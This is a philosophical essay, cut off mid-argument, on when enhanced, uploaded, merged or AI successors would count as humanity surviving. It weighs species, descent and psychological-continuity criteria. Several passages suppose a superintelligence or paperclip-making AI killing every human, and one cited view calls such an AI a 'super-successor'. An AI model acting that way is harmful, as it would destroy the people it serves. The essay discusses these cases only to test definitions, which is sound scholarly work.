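# When Enhanced, Uploaded or Merged Descendants Would Count as Humanity Surviving

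## The question and the cases that raise it

A survival guarantee is a lasting commitment, binding on whoever holds power, that humanity will not die out or be replaced. It matters most after the arrival of very advanced AI, when a few people, or the machines themselves, might be able to fix the long-run future for everyone else. The guarantee could become hard to interpret, because the same technology could change what people are by letting them rewrite their children's genes, run their minds on computers or join several minds into one. If only beings of that sort were alive in a thousand years, somebody would have to judge whether the guarantee had been kept. A survival criterion is a rule for deciding which future beings fulfil the guarantee.

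A criterion can go wrong in two ways. False inclusion means counting successors as surviving humanity when humanity has ended. A ruler relying on such a criterion could watch the last people die and still claim to have kept a commitment to preserve humanity. False exclusion means treating successors as outsiders when humanity continues through them. A ruler might then forbid changes that people had freely chosen, or deny protection to those who had already made them.

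### Agreement in words

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said that the question had many others implicit in it. When Douthat asked flatly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. Torres (2025) recounts the exchange in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Thiel went on to say that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, which Torres takes to mean becoming immortal creatures fundamentally unlike present humans. Uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, appealed to him less, and he said he would rather have his body than "just a computer program that simulates me".

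Before asking the question, Douthat had mentioned people in AI who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine, so he was presumably asking about the human race more or less as it is now. He and Thiel could both agree that "the human race should survive", but it is far from clear that they would agree on whether a world of Thiel's altered immortals would count as its survival.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025), a philosopher who works on the ethics of human extinction, imagines two people who both want to avoid it. One uses "human" to mean only the species *Homo sapiens*, and the other also includes any descendants with the right properties. Their agreement may be superficial, since the second person could spend a career trying to create successors that the first would find repugnant. Torres is a severe critic of transhumanism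 (the programme of using technology to take people beyond present human biology), and this influences the account, but the point does not depend on that criticism.

Public statements about extinction can be ambiguous in the same way. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argues that some notable signatories do not have the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* in mind. Torres mostly infers this from the movements to which the essay assigns them, and quotes no signatory explaining what the word meant in the statement. But the statement does not define extinction, so someone with either meaning in mind could have signed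 it honestly.

People who welcome successors also disagree about where those successors should come from. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) separates those who want transformed versions of human beings from those who want machines, built from scratch, to displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Journalists use "AI successionism" for the hope that built machines will inherit the world. Torres places Altman in the first group, because he has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for later uploading. Torres thinks both groups favour extinction, because transformed successors would in practice crowd out everyone else. People who expect transformed and untransformed humans to coexist reject that prediction. The distinction is useful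 either way, because only a transformed successor used to be one of us or descends from one of us.

So a guarantee without a criterion would leave the central matter open, and the people it was supposed to bind would have the most power over its meaning. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) run into the same difficulty in analysing risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines human extinction as the state in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. It concedes that an assessment which allowed successors to carry on humanity's prospects "would need to define continuity", but leaves the definition to whoever makes such an assessment. Some published definitions could serve as a survival criterion, but philosophers and others wrote them to explain what counts as a catastrophe, rather than to fix what a promise covers. There are also few of them. Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'*, a philosophy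 paper on what the word means, describes Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the study of existential risk, as one of the few writers who define the word at all.

### Six test cases

Six kinds of successor can be used to test what a definition of humanity's survival includes. None of them exists yet, though some people might regard early AI systems as forerunners of the last kind.

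- Edited descendants are biological descendants whose genes differ so much from ours that they can no longer interbreed with unmodified humans, that is, with members of *Homo sapiens* who have had no radical genetic, neural or digital alteration. An unbroken chain of parents and offspring still links them to people alive today. What they have lost is membership of the species, at least if interbreeding is the test of it.

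- A scanned upload is a computer emulation that engineers build from a scan of a person's brain, and the scan destroys the brain. Bostrom, in a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, counts the process as successful if it preserves the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

- A gradual upload is a person whose brain doctors replace with artificial parts, bit by bit, while it keeps working. The result could match a scanned upload in every physical detail. Only the route differs, so anyone who accepts one and refuses the other has to explain why the route matters.

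- A digital-born person is a mind of the same kind as an upload that was never a biological human. It might be the offspring, in some sense, of two uploads, or belong to the hundredth generation of a society whose founders uploaded themselves. It has no earlier human life to continue.

- A merged mind is one mind that several people, or people and an AI, join to form. Everyone who joined may have contributed memories and aims, yet a planet that once held billions of people could end up holding one. Altman's talk of merging may mean something much looser than this.

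- A built AI is an AI that engineers make from scratch with humanlike values. It is the control case, which every criterion has to rule in or out. If a criterion lets it in alongside the uploads, then whatever that criterion tracks, it is not a connection with particular human beings.

### What the existing definitions admit

Writers on existential risk, the risk of an event that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, have never used the word "humanity" consistently. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, collects examples. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote of threats to "our entire species", Bostrom wrote in 2002 of humankind as a whole being in peril, and other texts refer to intelligent life in general.

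In a 2013 paper, Bostrom settled on the wide definition of humanity, "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he saw nothing to suggest that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, he thought, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense and might be very desirable. The definition covers all six test cases, including the built AI. Torres points out that it would also cover a superintelligence that killed every human being, since the superintelligence would be intelligent and have originated on Earth. Humanity would then count as having survived.

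That consequence is less damaging to Bostrom than it may seem. His definition of an existential risk, which the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces, covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. He can therefore still call the killing an existential catastrophe if the machine then did nothing of worth. A promise that humanity will not die out has no such second clause unless someone adds one. If the promise used only the extinction part of Bostrom's definition, the superintelligence could keep it by killing everyone.

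Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also defines humanity widely, but for a different reason. As Finneron-Burns quotes him, he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and moral argument, and he adds that the term should include any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to. This definition would exclude a machine that ignored moral reasons, but would presumably include a built AI with humanlike values, a digital-born person and a merged mind. Ord still requires that we give rise to the new agents, but creating them from scratch seems to be enough.

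In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) first considers defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults with this. Extinction is certain eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe can only lie in its coming too early. And the species as such should not be the focus (Grilo 2024, a post of the same title, reproduces the passage). On her account, humans are special because they have a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence that has let us develop technology and might let us settle other worlds. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species, that would not in itself be a cause for concern. If enhanced posthumans, AI or even the mutated descendants of a rival animal replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they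 had both features. She therefore uses "humanity" as short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life.

That argument depends heavily on the words "impartial point of view". Greaves is asking what would be bad from no particular standpoint. People who asked for a survival guarantee would be asking on behalf of a particular group, themselves and those who come after them, and it would be odd to tell them that intelligent, contented descendants of raccoons had fulfilled it.

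Bostrom's definition counts the descendants in all six cases as humanity surviving. Ord's does too if they are moral agents, and Greaves's does if they are intelligent and sentient. If no computer could be conscious, Greaves's definition would include the edited descendants but exclude minds that ran wholly on computers. Sienicki and Sienicki's strict biological definition excludes all six, except perhaps a gradual upload whose body stays human. The definitions lack a principled line somewhere between the edited descendant and the built AI, where many people would expect one. The four main proposals would draw it by biological lineage, by the psychological continuity of persons, by recognisably human values, or by whether the successors see themselves as human.

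### Kinds of extinction

Torres distinguishes at least six types of human extinction and thinks three of them matter for AI. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently. In Torres's example, genetic engineering produces a new posthuman species within a generation or two, and the unmodified humans then die out. Final extinction happens when the species disappears and leaves no successors. This would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children and no machines carried on afterwards. Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres imagines a world that looks like ours, with people at work, in bars and at concerts, but none of them has any inner experience.

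The kinds of extinction can overlap. If an AI killed everyone to make paperclips, the extinction would be terminal, because the species would be gone, but not final, because the AI would be a successor. Anyone who thinks a successor ought to care about something better than paperclips would also consider it normative.

A guarantee against terminal extinction alone would protect *Homo sapiens* but not edited descendants once the last unmodified human had died. Guaranteeing only against final extinction would be worthless, since the paperclip maker would satisfy it. A guarantee against normative extinction requires a list of the attributes successors must have, and such a list is already a survival criterion, or a large part of one. The promise that humanity will not "die out or be replaced" is stronger than a promise against final extinction, but how much stronger depends on when a change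 in humanity amounts to its replacement.

### Being one of us, having moral status, and being good to have around

Part of the trouble with the wide definitions is that they answer several questions at once: whether a being is one of us, whether it has moral status (meaning that its interests count for their own sake), and whether it is good that it exists. Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers tend to include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it, and she does not think this is necessarily a mistake. For a survival guarantee it is at least a risk, because the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

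A pig has some moral status, but nobody thinks it is one of us. Humans who lived wretched lives under a permanent world tyranny, a case that Finneron-Burns calls "Hell on Earth", would plainly have moral status and, on the ordinary view, would also be one of us, though some utilitarians would say that it was better for such lives to end. In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to artificial creatures with better lives. His argument depends on the creatures having moral status and their existence being good, but it does not require them to be human, and he openly supposes that humanity ends. The roboticist Hans Moravec also spoke of the human race as gone, even though he counted the machines that would replace it as our children. Torres quotes his cheerful forecast of a world in which the human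 race has been swept away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Torres reports that Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* together with any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or otherwise. This definition makes moral status a condition for descendants to count as human. Whether the built AI qualifies also depends on whether "descendant" means offspring or anything that we cause to exist.

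The survival guarantee concerns who counts as part of humanity, not how they should be treated. Someone can hold that a built AI deserves full legal protection, and even that the world is better for having it, while denying that its existence fulfils a promise about humanity. Likewise, if edited descendants turned out not to count as humanity, that would not justify mistreating them.

### Persons and humanity

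The survival of a person also differs from the survival of humanity. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, but humanity has survived. Finneron-Burns reads Ord as treating humanity as a kind of corporate entity, which would continue even if everyone now alive were replaced by other people. She argues that people can also outlast humanity. In her case "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is over even though these two have survived. She also cites the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines successive generations that do not know any earlier generation existed. Frick says the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

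Uploading makes the difference between a person's survival and humanity's survival matter in practice. When Thiel said that he did not want a program that simulated him, he was talking about his own survival. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, thinks that uploading would be an expensive form of suicide. If he is right and everyone uploads, everyone dies. But everyone dies anyway, so whether humanity has ended depends on whether the uploads can be related to the dead roughly as children are to their parents. If he is wrong, and everyone wakes up inside a computer with memories and character intact, then *Homo sapiens* is extinct even though nobody has died.

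## Biological lineage: humanity as a species and its descendants

On the simplest criterion, which comes from zoology, humanity survives as long as *Homo sapiens* does. Finneron-Burns notes that on this reading humanity would go extinct just as the dodo did.

Defining humanity by biological descent has some practical advantages for a survival guarantee. Ancestry is hard to fake, whereas outsiders may be unable to check a claim that an AI shares human values. Biological descent is also a cautious criterion given uncertainty about consciousness. We have excellent grounds for expecting a human child to have experiences, because its parents had them and its brain works in the same way, and we have no comparable grounds for a computer program. A ruler who kept the species going would therefore be unlikely to end up with a world in which nobody felt anything.

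These reasons support using biology as a stand-in for something else, as the law uses age as a stand-in for maturity. Neither would apply to someone who was certain that uploads were conscious and that nobody was lying about them. The claim that lineage matters for its own sake needs a further argument.

### Kinship with our own kind

Finneron-Burns develops her definition from the worry that, if humanity were only reason, culture and accomplishment, machines could carry on all of it after the last human died, and there would be nothing to regret. Many people would answer that they want intelligence in human bodies and culture made by human bodies. She sympathises, but thinks they need to explain why the bodies matter apart from what they can do.

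Her explanation borrows a distinction from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams. Objectively, it makes no difference whether humans or robots make the discoveries, but subjectively it can matter a great deal, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with all of reason, culture and flourishing. Human bodies that had lost their reason to a virus would not count as humanity, and neither would a civilisation of uploads that could do everything we can.

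This draws on Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016) sets out and defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams starts from the idea that ethics comes from human beings, and that our actions have or lack importance only from a human point of view. Critics who regard a preference for humans as a prejudice usually want to replace it with a preference for certain properties, such as sentience, rationality or moral agency. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human matters to us too. If they are "simply better", the critic has to say from whose point of view, which is hard to do without imagining a universe that is on our side. So the critic's preference is no better justified than simply caring about human beings.

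Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or if they removed us. He suspects that people who value only the general properties might end up as collaborators. Those who resisted would be acting out of loyalty to their species, and he compares them to a people defending its identity against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. People would want a survival guarantee for a situation much like this one. They can object to losing *Homo sapiens* without believing that the cosmos requires it.

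The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks that we would have duties to radically enhanced beings, replies that species membership is arbitrary. He argues that it consists in being able to interbreed or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that neither matters morally. If half the people around us turned out to be made of silicon rather than carbon, he says, we would probably not be much bothered, so species cannot be what matters. Grau answers that what matters for Williams is the everyday idea of a kind to which we belong, not the taxonomists' concept. According to Grau, the everyday idea is older than genetics and would include the silicon neighbours.

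This answer seems to rescue Williams's position, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a biological criterion. If the silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, then the loyalty is not to cells and chromosomes. The philosophers Grau relies on differ about how much biology the everyday idea contains. Timothy Chappell describes a population that shares a genetic heritage, a physiology and a way of behaving, whereas Raimond Gaita holds that our conception of humankind depends little on the scientific test. On Gaita's view, an upload who had been someone's sister for forty years might well remain one of us.

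Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds the appeal to kinship unpersuasive for a different reason. If kinship is to guide practical choices, such as those between policies, we ought to have a good enough reason to care about it. Williams would presumably reply that demands for reasons have to stop somewhere, and that one could equally demand a reason to care about sentience. I think that reply defends a person's own attachments better than it defends a guarantee. A guarantee also binds people who do not share those attachments, and it may stop them from editing their children or uploading themselves, so they can fairly ask for a better reason than that other people care.

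Finneron-Burns also draws a stronger conclusion than kinship supports. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for it to die out with them. But people who love their families more than strangers usually still care whether the strangers live. Kinship can explain why we would count a civilisation of uploads as a loss of humanity without implying that the civilisation is worth no more than an empty planet.

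### What makes a species

Even if kinship justifies a biological criterion, the criterion must still determine which organisms belong to the species. Rueda's *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* lists three things that accounts of a species generally have in common: genealogy, similarity of the genome and the potential for interbreeding. People alive today share all three, but edited descendants could descend from us and still have very different genomes or be unable to interbreed with unedited humans.

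The biological species concept, championed by the zoologist Ernst Mayr, defines a species as a population whose members can reproduce with each other but not with outsiders. On this test, edited descendants who could not reproduce with unedited humans would be outside the species. The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the same test to say when enhancement has gone too far. He argues that posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created reproductive barriers.

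The interbreeding test is fairly clear, but its results can be unrelated to anything people care about. Doctors might rearrange some chromosomes to prevent a disease, creating a population that could not have children with the rest of us but was otherwise just like us. They might also transform temperament and intellect beyond recognition without affecting fertility. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, adds that Agar has taken the concept straight from the evolutionary past. Reproductive barriers matter in nature because they keep gene pools apart. They would matter much less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, and the concept does not apply to beings that reproduce without sex.

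Genetic similarity is a matter of degree, with no obvious cut-off. There is also no list of traits to use instead. *The Ontological Status of Species* (1988), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, reports that biologists have struggled to find traits shared by all members of a species and found in nothing else.

Edited descendants fare much better under a test of shared ancestry, because editing cannot change who their great-grandparents were. Whales are likewise still mammals, though they look little like other mammals. But a species' descendants remain its descendants however much they change. We probably descend from *Homo erectus*, yet we do not normally say that *Homo erectus* still exists. Shared ancestry can show that a being belongs to our branch of the tree of life, but not whether the species at the base of that branch survives.

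The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull proposed a more radical answer, that a species is an individual rather than a kind of thing. Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) argues that species can play their part in evolution only if they are historical entities, each with a location in space and time, rather than classes that could have members anywhere and at any time. On this view, an organism belongs to *Homo sapiens* roughly as a cell belongs to a body, by being part of it. A perfect copy of a human being that arose by chance on a distant planet would not be human, but edited descendants could be, however much they had changed, just as an oak is the same individual as the sapling it grew from. Finneron-Burns similarly likens humanity to a forest, which lasts only as long as new trees replace the old ones.

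On Hull's view, the important question about edited descendants is whether the population has split. If everybody changed together, there would be one continuous lineage with no obvious end. If some people edited their children and others refused, the edited population might become a new species while the old one continued. Under a convention that goes back to the entomologist Willi Hennig, a parent species ceases to exist whenever its lineage divides in two. Humanity would then end when a space colony became a separate species, even if nobody on Earth had changed. The convention may make evolutionary trees tidier, but it would be absurd to use it in a guarantee of humanity's survival.

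*The individuality of species* (Quarfood 1999) surveys Hull's arguments and the philosopher Philip Kitcher's objections to them, and concludes that we can think of species as individuals but don't have to. If that is right, biology will not settle what the guarantee means, because a ruler could choose the concept of species that suits their purpose, as biologists can.

Neanderthals show that the line between species is already blurred. Their ancestors and ours separated more than half a million years ago, and many anthropologists classify them as a separate species. A draft Neanderthal genome, published in 2010 by a team led by the geneticist Svante Pääbo, showed that the two groups interbred. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa inherited roughly two per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. On a strict interbreeding test, that makes us one species. But some stretches of our genome,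 including much of the X chromosome, contain almost no Neanderthal DNA, and many geneticists think this is partly because some hybrids were less fertile. Edited descendants might face a similar partial barrier, with some couples able to have children, others unable to, and others able to only with a clinic's help.

The Neanderthals are also a reason to doubt that having descendants is enough for a species to survive. They have billions of living descendants, but few people would say that a promise to the Neanderthals that they would not die out or be replaced had been kept.

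### Extinction by transformation

A species can also end without any catastrophe. Suppose that each human generation has children who differ slightly from their parents. After enough generations, the differences would be so large that biologists would classify the living population as a new species. *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, although no family line had been cut short. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction.

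Rueda explains how genetic technology might speed up the process. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 can delete, replace or insert genetic material, and changes to eggs, sperm or embryos pass to later generations. Doctors could even add genes from other animals to give people superior physical abilities. The changes would build up until the altered genome differed so much from ours that couples from the two populations could not have viable offspring, which Rueda treats as the point at which the groups diverge. Once the last unmodified human had died, enhancement would have caused human extinction, and Rueda notes that people might even have sought this deliberately.

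He then asks whether they ought to. Savulescu has argued that parents who are going to have a child should choose the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda extends this argument to humanity as a whole. If posthuman lives would be much better than human ones, we may have a duty to direct enhancement towards creating them, and a strict utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally, might accept our extinction to bring them about. If each posthuman life held twice the welfare of a human life, a posthuman future could contain more value than a human one even with a smaller population.

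Rueda rejects this duty. Many people would refuse to take part, so the two populations would probably have to live side by side, perhaps with one dominating the other. The burdens would fall on generations who never saw the benefit, and an asteroid or a nuclear war might end the project halfway. We also do not know what posthumans would value, so we might be working towards a utopia that they did not want. These seem to me good objections to a deliberate programme of replacement. They are much weaker against people gradually becoming something else because each generation wanted healthier children. Rueda admits that moderate enhancement might unintentionally lead to a new species in the very long run.

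A guarantee of humanity's survival that only *Homo sapiens* can fulfil is therefore very demanding. To be sure of keeping it, a ruler would have to limit even modest inherited improvements. If the guarantee had no time limit, a complete ban on them would not be enough, because people would continue to evolve naturally and someone would eventually have to stop the human genome from changing.

Finneron-Burns presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not think humanity had gone extinct if we evolved into another species of *Homo*. She says evolution would probably give the new species even higher capacities than ours. That is too optimistic, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and she herself mentions a scenario of Bostrom's in which people evolve to be very numerous and unintelligent. Her definition of "human" also leaves this case unclear.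 She notes that scientists use the word for the whole genus *Homo*, but she restricts it to *Homo sapiens* because the other species have died out. That reason would no longer apply if a new species of *Homo* were alive.

### Membership, descent and wide descent

A lineage criterion could therefore require membership of *Homo sapiens*, require only biological descent from present humans, or allow a wider kind of descent that includes the things people make.

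Roden, a philosopher, develops the wide notion because he thinks posthumans might come from altered reproduction, AI research, uploading or some process nobody has thought of yet. He also argues that human beings were never purely a product of biology. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so people changed their descendants' bodies by inventing a technology. He uses the term "Wide Human" for the whole network of people, languages, institutions and machines that has grown up in this way. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it in return is part of it. His examples include domesticated animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

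A being is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of this network, whether biological, technological or mixed, or by an earlier wide human descendant. An AI that engineers designed therefore qualifies. Because the definition is recursive, so does another AI that the first one designed, and so on without end.

Roden does not offer this as a test of whether humanity has survived, and he says explicitly that a wide descendant need not be human in any sense. His disconnection thesis holds that such a being stops being human when technical change has taken it out of the Wide Human, so that it can function and reproduce independently, or when it descends from a being to which this has happened. He compares this to a new species budding off from an old one. The test is whether the being has left the network, whatever its intrinsic properties. An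 AI with no feelings would still belong to the Wide Human if it needed human engineers to maintain it, while a settlement of gentle, cultured edited descendants would have left if they had become unable to take part in human society and could manage without it.

If wide descent were a survival criterion, false inclusion would be almost unavoidable. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose that if extinction threatened, we should build humanoid robots as our "heirs" to preserve what is valuable in us. They suggest that even an AI that wiped us out before the heirs were ready could count as a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have descendants. They concede that biological and digital entities differ, but for someone relying on a survival guarantee, it also matters that the AI would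 have killed every human, while Cain killed only his brother.

### Sauchelli's property H

Sauchelli wants a conception of "us" between strict species membership and wide descent, one that includes some of our descendants but leaves out dangerous AI. In his example, environmental damage causes all our successors to develop inherited traits that biologists would rightly regard as marks of a new species. These successors can still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people who worry about existential risk would not call this our extinction.

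He therefore defines a property, H, which a being has if it is a member of *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The proper relation includes ancestry of a kind biologists would recognise and can also include cultural succession, meaning that the organism has kept what it needs to appreciate and develop our culture. In a version for animalists, who think each of us is a biological organism, he adds traits typical of our genus, such as walking on two legs, tool use, language and complex social organisation.

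He finds several problems with H. People who believe that they could survive as uploads cannot define humanity's extinction as the disappearance of H, because on their view we could lose H and still exist. He considers adding a requirement for a biological nervous system of the kind that a mind like ours needs, but this would pick out the right beings only if minds could not exist in anything else. For the animalist's version, it is unclear whether an open-ended "either this or something related to it" could be what we fundamentally are.

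Both objections are weaker against a survival criterion than against a theory of what we are. Sauchelli assumes that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same things, but they could refer to different things if everyone uploaded, and a guarantee might be meant to protect the species as well as the individuals. Open-ended lists are also acceptable in a promise, and laws and wills often use them.

His remaining case is harder to answer. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with non-biological material, keeping just the upper parts of their brains or their nervous systems. They might even return to biological bodies later. The replacement would disrupt the organism so much that a follower of H would have to say we had gone extinct, although the same people would apparently have been thinking and talking throughout. If that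 is a false exclusion, as many would think, the guarantee should track something other than the organism.

### The six cases

The table gives the verdict of each version on the six test cases. Membership means that a being could interbreed with unmodified humans.

| Case | Membership of *Homo sapiens* | Biological descent | Property H | Wide descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descendants | No | Yes | Yes, if they keep enough of our traits | Yes |
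| Scanned upload | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual upload | Only with a living human body | Only with a living human body | Only with a living human body | Yes |
| Digital-born person | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merged mind | Only if its members keep living human bodies | Only if its members keep living human bodies | Only if its members keep living human bodies | Yes |
| Built AI | No | No | No | Yes |

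After a gradual upload, someone with an artificial brain and an otherwise ordinary body could still have children with an unmodified human, and so passes every test. Someone in Sauchelli's case, with an ordinary brain and an artificial body, fails every test except wide descent. This is odd, because most people would expect the brain to matter more. The result for the merged mind is also odd, since a billion linked bodies sharing one mind would pass as easily as a billion separate people.

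Species membership and biological descent give different answers only for edited descendants, and there the answer from descent is more attractive. But descent gives that answer whatever the descendants have become. If engineers bred from us, over many generations, a creature with no more inner life than an oyster, the chain of parents and offspring would be unbroken, and the result would satisfy a guarantee worded in terms of descent. In a faintly similar case, laboratories still grow cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951, and in 1991 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed classifying them as a new species. A careful drafter could exclude the cells because they multiply by division and are not anyone's children, but the oyster-like creatures really would be our descendants. Property H excludes them only because it requires descendants to keep enough of what we are like,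 and with that requirement, ancestry is no longer enough to decide whether humanity has survived.

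## Psychological continuity: humanity as persons who carry on

In Sauchelli's scenario of a deteriorating environment, people keep little more than their brains, but they would still remember their childhoods, argue with their spouses and finish work they had begun. Anyone who thinks they have survived probably thinks so for that reason. The corresponding criterion is that humanity survives if its people do, whatever bodies they have.

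This criterion also covers a catastrophe that the biological ones miss. Sauchelli observes that if our survival depends on memory, an event that broke everyone's chains of memory would count as an existential risk. On a psychological view, everyone would have died, even though their bodies could go on living and having children.

### Connectedness and continuity

In the seventeenth century, John Locke made memory the test of whether someone is the same person as before. Taken literally, the test is too strict, because it implies that nobody can forget anything they have done. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the example of putting on his shirt that morning, which he had certainly done but could not remember.

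Parfit repairs the test with two definitions. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when someone has, from one day to the next, at least half as many links as almost everybody ordinarily has. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. He needs both notions because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not.

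Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 4,000 direct links normally join a person on one day to the same person on the next, so the threshold for strong connectedness is 2,000. Each day, one in a thousand of the remaining links to any earlier day lapses, while new experiences form new links. After a little under two years, fewer than 2,000 links join a woman to herself on the first day, so she is no longer strongly connected to the person she was then. After twenty years about three remain. But thousands of links join each day to the next, so the chain has never broken and she is the same person. Real forgetting is much less even, since most of a day's memories go within weeks and a native language lasts for life.

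Now suppose engineers scan her brain. If the upload starts with 3,600 of the 4,000 links, the chain continues into the computer. If it starts with 1,500, the chain breaks, and whoever wakes up is a new person with some of her memories.

The threshold is lax about cumulative change. If technicians replaced half of someone's links every night, the person who woke each morning would just pass when compared with the person of the evening before, but after twelve nights only about one of the original 4,000 links would be left. Parfit thinks connectedness is more important than continuity, and a guarantee that ignored connectedness would let a ruler turn a population into entirely different people within a fortnight. But a guarantee that required strong connectedness with people as they are today would fail in a couple of years through ordinary forgetting.

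### Why uploads qualify

In Parfit's full criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. Whether a person could survive uploading depends on what counts as the right kind of cause, and Parfit offers three versions. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all.

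Parfit imagines a machine that destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, so that another machine can build an exact replica from new matter. On the narrow version the replica is someone else, and on the wide versions it is the traveller. Parfit thinks that we need not choose between them. He compares the case to an artificial eye that gives a blind person the same visual experiences as a natural one, through a different but reliable process. Even if this did not count as really seeing, it would be just as good. In the same way, continuity with an abnormal cause might be just as good as identity, even if it is not identity.

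Making an upload from a scan follows the same steps as making Parfit's replica, and a reliable process carries the psychological links forward. But the replica has a new organic brain and the upload has none, so the argument extends to uploads only if a computer can have memories and intentions, which depends partly on whether uploads are conscious. If a computer can have them, the psychological criterion includes uploads for the same reason that it includes a person who wakes up after an operation.

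### The rival view: we are animals

The philosopher Eric Olson, in *To be human is to be animal*, compares uploading with life after death. An animal cannot live on after its death, so if we can, we are not animals. Belief in uploading raises the same difficulty for people with no religion. Animalists like Olson think that each of us is an organism. On this view, a scan may produce a conscious being in a computer who is psychologically just like you, but copying information out of an organism's brain does not move the organism into the computer. Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* describes the movement's ultimate goal as freedom from the limits of being human, ideally by ceasing to be biological. If we are organisms, we could not have that future.

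Animalism has a strong argument for it. A human animal is sitting where you are, it has your brain, and it seems to be thinking. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in your chair, and you could not tell which one you were. The simplest conclusion is that you are the animal.

Animalism has an awkward consequence for brain transplants. Parfit says that the person who wakes up after a heart transplant is the recipient, not the dead donor. He says that someone whose whole brain is moved into a twin's body is also the recipient, because getting a new body is the extreme case of getting new organs. Animalism implies that the person instead stays behind as the body without a brain, for as long as machines keep it alive, which few people would accept about their own operation.

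A person need not be an animal, though, even if all of us are. In an essay defending animalism, Olson allows that gods or angels might be people without being animals, and adds that a patient in a permanent vegetative state is a human animal we might not want to call a person. An upload could likewise be a person, with a person's moral claims, and still not be one of us.

So if a guarantee promised only that there would always be some of us in this sense, a ruler could keep it by maintaining a planet of permanently unconscious patients. One version of animalism that Sauchelli describes would even count corpses. Animalists can fairly reply that they are explaining what we are, not what we should want to preserve. But that reply leaves room for a guarantee that covers uploads, because people might accept that they are organisms and still care more about their memories and projects carrying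 on.

### An upload copied twice

The condition against branching matters for uploading because an uploaded mind would be a file that could be run more than once. Parfit introduces the problem with an imagined surgery. He is one of identical triplets, and his body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Each of the two people who wake up believes that he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life and has his character.

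Parfit would have survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other, since people do survive with a single hemisphere. He therefore asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He cannot be just one of the two resulting people, because nothing favours either. He can hardly be both, because they are separate people who might one day play tennis without recognising each other. He concludes that the best description is that he is neither.

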